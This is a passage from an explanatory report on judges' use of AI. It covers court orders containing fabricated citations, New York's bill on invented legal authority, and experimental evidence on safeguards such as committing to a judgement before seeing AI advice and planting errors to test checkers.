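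Neals has since put his ban in writing and strengthened the review. A written rule will help staff who don't know what the judge wants, but it might not have stopped this intern, who had already disregarded the law school's policy. The ban is also narrower than it sounds, since Neals notes that users cannot avoid the AI now built into ordinary research tools. His citation checker uses AI too, although clerks must verify its work. Some other judges and law professors thought he had drawn the wrong lesson and that courts would gain more by embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

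Wingate added checks on drafts but did not announce a ban on AI. A second law clerk now reviews every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases should expose invented ones even if the reviewer is tired, because staff won't find them on Westlaw. It is less useful for catching real cases that AI has misdescribed, because someone still has to read the printout.

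It would also not prevent most of the errors in his order. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, among them the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants who had not been sued. The order cited statements from four people who do not appear in the record, and it attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it. If the clerk used Perplexity only to compile what was on the docket, these errors came from a kind of summarising, which most courts permit.

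### The corrected order

Wingate replaced the order within days. On 22 October 2026, the regional federal appeals court found that the corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that a news site, Mississippi Today, had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. The appeals court cancelled the longer-lasting injunction Wingate had later issued against the law and sent the case to a different judge, but imposed no sanction.

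This finding weakens the explanation that the problem was posting an unreviewed draft. Chambers produced the corrected version after lawyers had listed errors in the first, when everyone involved had a strong reason to check, and it still contained an invented case.

In August 2025 Wingate's court had described the original inaccuracies as "clerical". Wingate later explained that the word meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning. This resembles the distinction that task-level boundaries make between preparing a decision and making it, but the distinction worked poorly here, because an order that blocks a law partly over phrases the law does not contain has a mistake in its reasoning, even if the mistake entered during preparation. The appeals court also faulted what it saw as misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, which are not attributed to AI in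 the letters.

Much of the harm fell on the people who had challenged the law. Arrington notes that the state can enforce the law again while the case continues, although the appeals court did not decide whether it is constitutional.

The incident also nearly left a much thinner public record. Both judges removed their flawed orders from public view, saying they did not want anyone to rely on them. The Mississippi court refused a request to restore the original. According to Robinson, the appeals court called itself "lucky" that the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion.

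### New York's bill on invented authorities

The two federal cases also prompted a New York bill, S.10741, which State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in 2026. In her written justification, Hinchey argues that New York should act before "comparable judicial failures" cause harm there. Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) mentions no such failure in the state's own courts.

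The bill would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly include, rely on or adopt fabricated legal authority. Despite the headline, using AI in an opinion would not in itself be misconduct. The bill also excuses good-faith interpretation and minor errors that a judge can quickly correct. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would have to consider how many authorities were invented, whether they affected the outcome, what training or checking procedures applied, and whether the judge repeated the error or promptly corrected it.

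The bill therefore regulates the finished opinion, not how the work is divided between judge and AI. A judge who had AI decide a case and write the whole opinion would comply if every citation was real. This makes the bill much easier to enforce than a task-level boundary, since a commission can look up a citation but not who did the reasoning. The bill also does not clearly cover all the conduct that prompted it. Invented plaintiffs and witness statements are not legal authority, so its central prohibition would not cover most of the errors in the first Mississippi order. Neals might not have violated it either, because a judge who doesn't know that an intern used ChatGPT has not knowingly included anything false, and a commission would have to decide whether his verbal rule and skipped review amounted to recklessness.

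### Why invented citations dominate the record

Incidents are good evidence of how a boundary fails. In both chambers the person who used AI was a junior, while court guidance focuses mainly on what judges may do. Neals did not know that someone had broken his ban until the lawyers' letter arrived. Before then, he could sincerely have told a researcher that nobody in his chambers used AI, and some of the 45% of judges who gave that answer in the survey may be in the same position.

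The two orders that Grassley pursued are poor evidence of how often boundaries fail, because nobody knows what share of such orders readers notice. Two orders among more than 1,700 judges suggest a rare problem if readers notice every one, but there were about 200 if readers notice only one in a hundred. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts told the Senate that it does not systematically track, at national level, even the action judges take over suspected AI use in lawyers' filings.

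Detection also depends on who is reading. Opposing lawyers found the errors in New Jersey and Mississippi, and journalists found the non-existent case law in Quebec. A benefit claimant without a lawyer is much less likely to look up a citation, and few reporters read tribunal decisions.

An invented case is unusually easy to prove, because anyone with a legal database can search for it and find nothing. If the intern had instead asked ChatGPT which side had the better argument, accepted its answer, and then found real cases to support it, the opinion would have contained no false quotation and the defence lawyers would have had nothing to report to the judge. It would be similarly hard to detect that a tribunal judge had disbelieved a claimant because an AI summary left out the psychiatrist's letter. Her reasons would cite real evidence, and she might not know that the summary had shaped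 them.

Invented citations should become rarer as research tools improve and more chambers check every cited case. The number of reported incidents could then fall even as judges hand over more of their reasoning to AI.

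## Tests of measures that keep a boundary in place

A court that looks for misuse of AI only by checking for false citations will miss most of it. It could instead require judges to record their own view before consulting AI, test them with planted errors, or supply an AI tool and log how they use it. Researchers have tested some of these measures, but mostly on doctors, airport staff and online volunteers.

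### Committing to a judgement first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion.

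| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

The three forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost because of the wrong suggestions. They did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait. People also tended to like and trust the more protective designs less. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, also found that answering first gave some protection.

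People still revise towards the AI's estimate after committing to their own. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and further under time pressure. Someone who estimated that 20% of cells were cancerous, and then saw an AI estimate of 40%, would typically end up near 30%. This can be sensible if the AI's estimate reflects evidence the person missed, but not if both estimates rest on the same evidence.

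People can be more selective about following AI advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants judged whether faces matched and, in one condition, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and switched 59% of the time when the reverse was true. But their overall accuracy was no better than with the other way of showing advice.

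Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American doctors who each diagnosed up to six written cases. One group could see the analysis of a customised GPT-4 from the start. The other answered first, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. The AI-first group scored 85% on average, while the other group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. The 3-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. After seeing the AI's analysis, the doctors who answered first improved their score on those decisions in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

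The AI alone scored higher than the unaided doctors, so following it closely usually helped, which makes committing first look like a disadvantage here. The researchers planted no errors, so they did not measure the protection that a commit-first rule is supposed to give.

The AI had also read the second group's answers. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% when the AI went first. A later paper, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), describes the risk in its title. A judge who wants a second opinion from an AI should therefore not give it her own note.

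When a professional commits to a view also matters. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), physicians in simulated timed emergencies often chose an answer before they had seen all the information, and they changed only 11% of their first answers. A judge who had to record a view on credibility after reading the file might likewise stick to it through the hearing, so she should record it after hearing the claimant.

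Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found in an experiment with 290 people that designs built around a recommendation made participants settle for less evidence, even when their accuracy did not change. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Experiments that measure only accuracy can miss this effect, which matters to courts and tribunals because a tool that lowered their standard of proof unnoticed would be unfair to one of the parties.

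Committing first takes time. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors who did so took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds once the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. But the rule creates a record of every change of mind, which is more informative than an override rate. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this order for that reason. Committing first may also reassure the people affected. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that, in written scenarios, aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when doctors consulted it only after forming their own view.

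### Planted errors

Airports have long tested X-ray screeners with fake threats. A system called threat image projection inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately tells her whether the threat was fake. If it was, she inspects the bag again with the fake image removed. Airports use the fakes to measure performance and to keep screeners used to finding threats, since people often miss targets that rarely appear.

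In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images of prohibited items, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the planted images were also better at catching real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had odds nearly 50% higher of passing such a test. The score therefore reflects real skill, though screeners caught a larger share of the planted items than of the real ones.

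One reason may be that some fakes are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged 34% of a sample of 600 images to be unrealistic in some way. A bomb might appear to float above a tray, for example. Neither study tested whether planting fakes makes screeners better at finding real threats.

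A tribunal could plant errors in AI summaries to test whether judges catch them, but it would struggle to score individual judges. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed about 100 planted images for a minimally reliable score, and considerably more if the score was to have consequences for her. If judges needed a similar number and 3% of summaries contained a planted error, each judge would have to check more than 3,000 summaries. Pooling results across the tribunal is more practical, because a hundred planted errors in total would be enough to estimate the share that judges catch (d in the checking formula) to within about ten percentage points.

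*EduPanel* (2026) describes something close to this for AI-assisted judgement. Researchers planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and experts checked the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Even 55% is below the 71% break-even rate in the earlier checking example.

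Using more AI for checking would help with some errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Leaving the psychiatrist's letter out of a summary is the same kind of error.

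Planting errors in live appeals could also harm claimants. The tribunal would have to reveal each error before the judge decided, as airports reveal planted threats before a bag goes through. Using closed appeals would be safer, but judges would know they were being tested and would probably check more carefully than usual.

### Tools that the institution supplies and logs

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, found that only one of 63 AI conferences and one of 48 medical journals had their own AI reviewing in place. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, had earlier tried a more limited tool that commented on reviews after people had written them. It suggested ways to make a review clearer or more specific, and reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

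Zou and Thakkar's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes a trial that randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to receive LLM feedback and 22,364 to receive none. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews. Machine-learning researchers who did not know which version was the revised one judged that the feedback had improved quality in 89% of cases. Acceptance decisions did not differ significantly between the two groups.

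This is good evidence that a conference can give reviewers help with a permitted task without changing its average verdict, at least when the help comes after they have reached their verdicts. Zou and Thakkar do not report whether the tool reduced the use of outside chatbots, which it would have to do to keep a boundary in place.

The NeurIPS 2026 experiment comes closer to testing a boundary. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign participating reviewers to one of three conditions: no AI, a chatbot inside the reviewing system with minimal guidance on how to use it, or the same chatbot with structured guidance. They log everything reviewers type and everything the chatbot returns. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer was in.

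Comparing the last two conditions should show whether guidance changes what people ask for, and the logs should be more reliable than reviewers' recollections. NeurIPS's description of the experiment contains no results. The participants are volunteers who know the organisers are recording them, and the logs cannot capture a reviewer's use of ChatGPT in another window.

JudgeGPT's logs contain requests for reserved work, which perhaps few of the Pakistani judges would have admitted to in a survey. But a judge's prompts can expose how she is thinking about a case, so a court that logs them has to decide who may read them. A government that is a party to the appeal should not have access.

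### Working without AI and testing unaided skill

The evidence for scheduled work without AI is indirect and inconsistent. The Japanese colonoscopy centre in effect gave its doctors regular practice without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. However, the centre had no comparison group of doctors who always used AI, so the practice may not explain the result. The Polish doctors had similar practice, but their detection rate fell.

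Periodic tests are easier to enforce than practice. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many planted images must retrain and pass an image test before they resume work, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues. These checks identify people whose skill is inadequate, whether they lost it or never had it, but they do not show that retraining restores the skill for long. For judges, the main drawback of both practice and tests would be the time they take.

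### Explaining a paper on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI freely but tests their understanding. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies this on the grounds that AI now lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them, and that such authors could not answer basic questions about their work at the conference.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require each paper submitted for 2027 to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author appears on screen and explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

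The committee calls its policies experiments, but it has no comparison group. STOC's *Call for Papers* sets 1 February 2027 as the date for decisions. The public list of submissions to STOC had 1,665 papers, and watching a 25-minute video for each would take nearly 700 hours. An author could also rehearse a script that AI wrote, so live questions would be a harder test.

A court could ask a judge to explain a credibility finding to a colleague without using the AI program. This would expose a judge who had signed a draft she did not understand, but not one who fully understood the AI's reasoning and had adopted it in place of her own. STOC can accept that limitation because it cares whether authors understand their results, not whether they found them unaided. A court that reserves a decision for a judge cares both that she understands the decision and that she reached it unaided.

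### Sanctions and lighter workloads

Penalties are meant to deter people who know the rule and are tempted to break it. ICML warned that it might reject all the papers of a reviewer who failed in their duties, and later rejected papers over violations of its AI rules, but it had no comparison group without penalties. Penalties deter people only if they expect to be caught, and they are less likely to expect that under a task-level boundary than under a ban.

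A lighter workload reduces the temptation to cross the boundary. It might also reduce anchoring, since *Stuck on Suggestions* found that people move further towards the AI's suggestions under time pressure. The EU already limits airport security screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting images at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

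Conferences can try to limit submissions. For 2027, ICLR set a maximum of 20 papers per author, and one paper for authors new to the field. Even so, STOC's organisers put ICLR's submissions at 60,000, three times the previous year's number, though there might have been more without the limits. A tribunal can't limit appeals this way, so it needs more judges or has to accept a longer queue.

### The measures in order of evidence

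| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Commit-first rule | Anchoring | Several randomised experiments; partial protection |
| Planted errors | Poor checking; lost skill | Strong as a measurement; weak as a remedy |
| Supplied and logged tool | Confusion about the line; temptation | Large trial of help after writing; effect on forbidden use unknown |
| Lighter workload | Temptation; anchoring | Experiments on time pressure, not on caseloads |
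| Work without AI, skill tests | Lost skill | Indirect and inconsistent |
| Sanctions | Temptation | Records of enforcement, with no comparison |
| Explaining the work | Signing without understanding | No results yet |

Confusion about where the boundary lies may be the easiest failure to fix, since training changed what Pakistani judges asked JudgeGPT to do. A tool supplied to judges could give the same guidance when a judge types a doubtful request.

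### An arrangement for the benefit appeal

A tribunal could combine most of these measures as follows.

1. The tribunal supplies a program that indexes the file, finds passages and links each line of a summary to its source. The program declines to assess the claimant or draft findings, and it logs requests. One experiment supports highlighting passages. The refusals are untested.
2. The judge reads the file before opening the summary, then hears the claimant. Each panel member separately records whether they believe the claimant on each disputed activity, and why, in a note the program cannot read. Experiments support committing first, but not with judges or on credibility.
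3. The judge may then ask the program for every passage about a disputed activity and compare the results with her note. If she changes her mind, she records which evidence changed it. This step is untested.
4. In one appeal in ten, chosen at random, the panel works without AI. This is untested as a way to preserve judges' skill.
5. Every few months, judges check AI summaries of closed appeals that contain planted errors, including a missing letter. The tribunal publishes the pooled result and does not rank individuals. Airports have tested the method, but not on documents.
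6. For a small sample of appeals, a colleague asks the judge to explain a credibility finding. This is untested.

The combination is also untested, and would take time the tribunal doesn't have. If it added 10% to the time each appeal takes, the tribunal would close about 2,800 fewer appeals a quarter with the same number of judges. Under that pressure, a judge might write her first note in ten seconds, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers. The tribunal could first introduce the combination at a few randomly chosen hearing centres, and record how long judges spend on their notes and how often their final findings differ from those notes.
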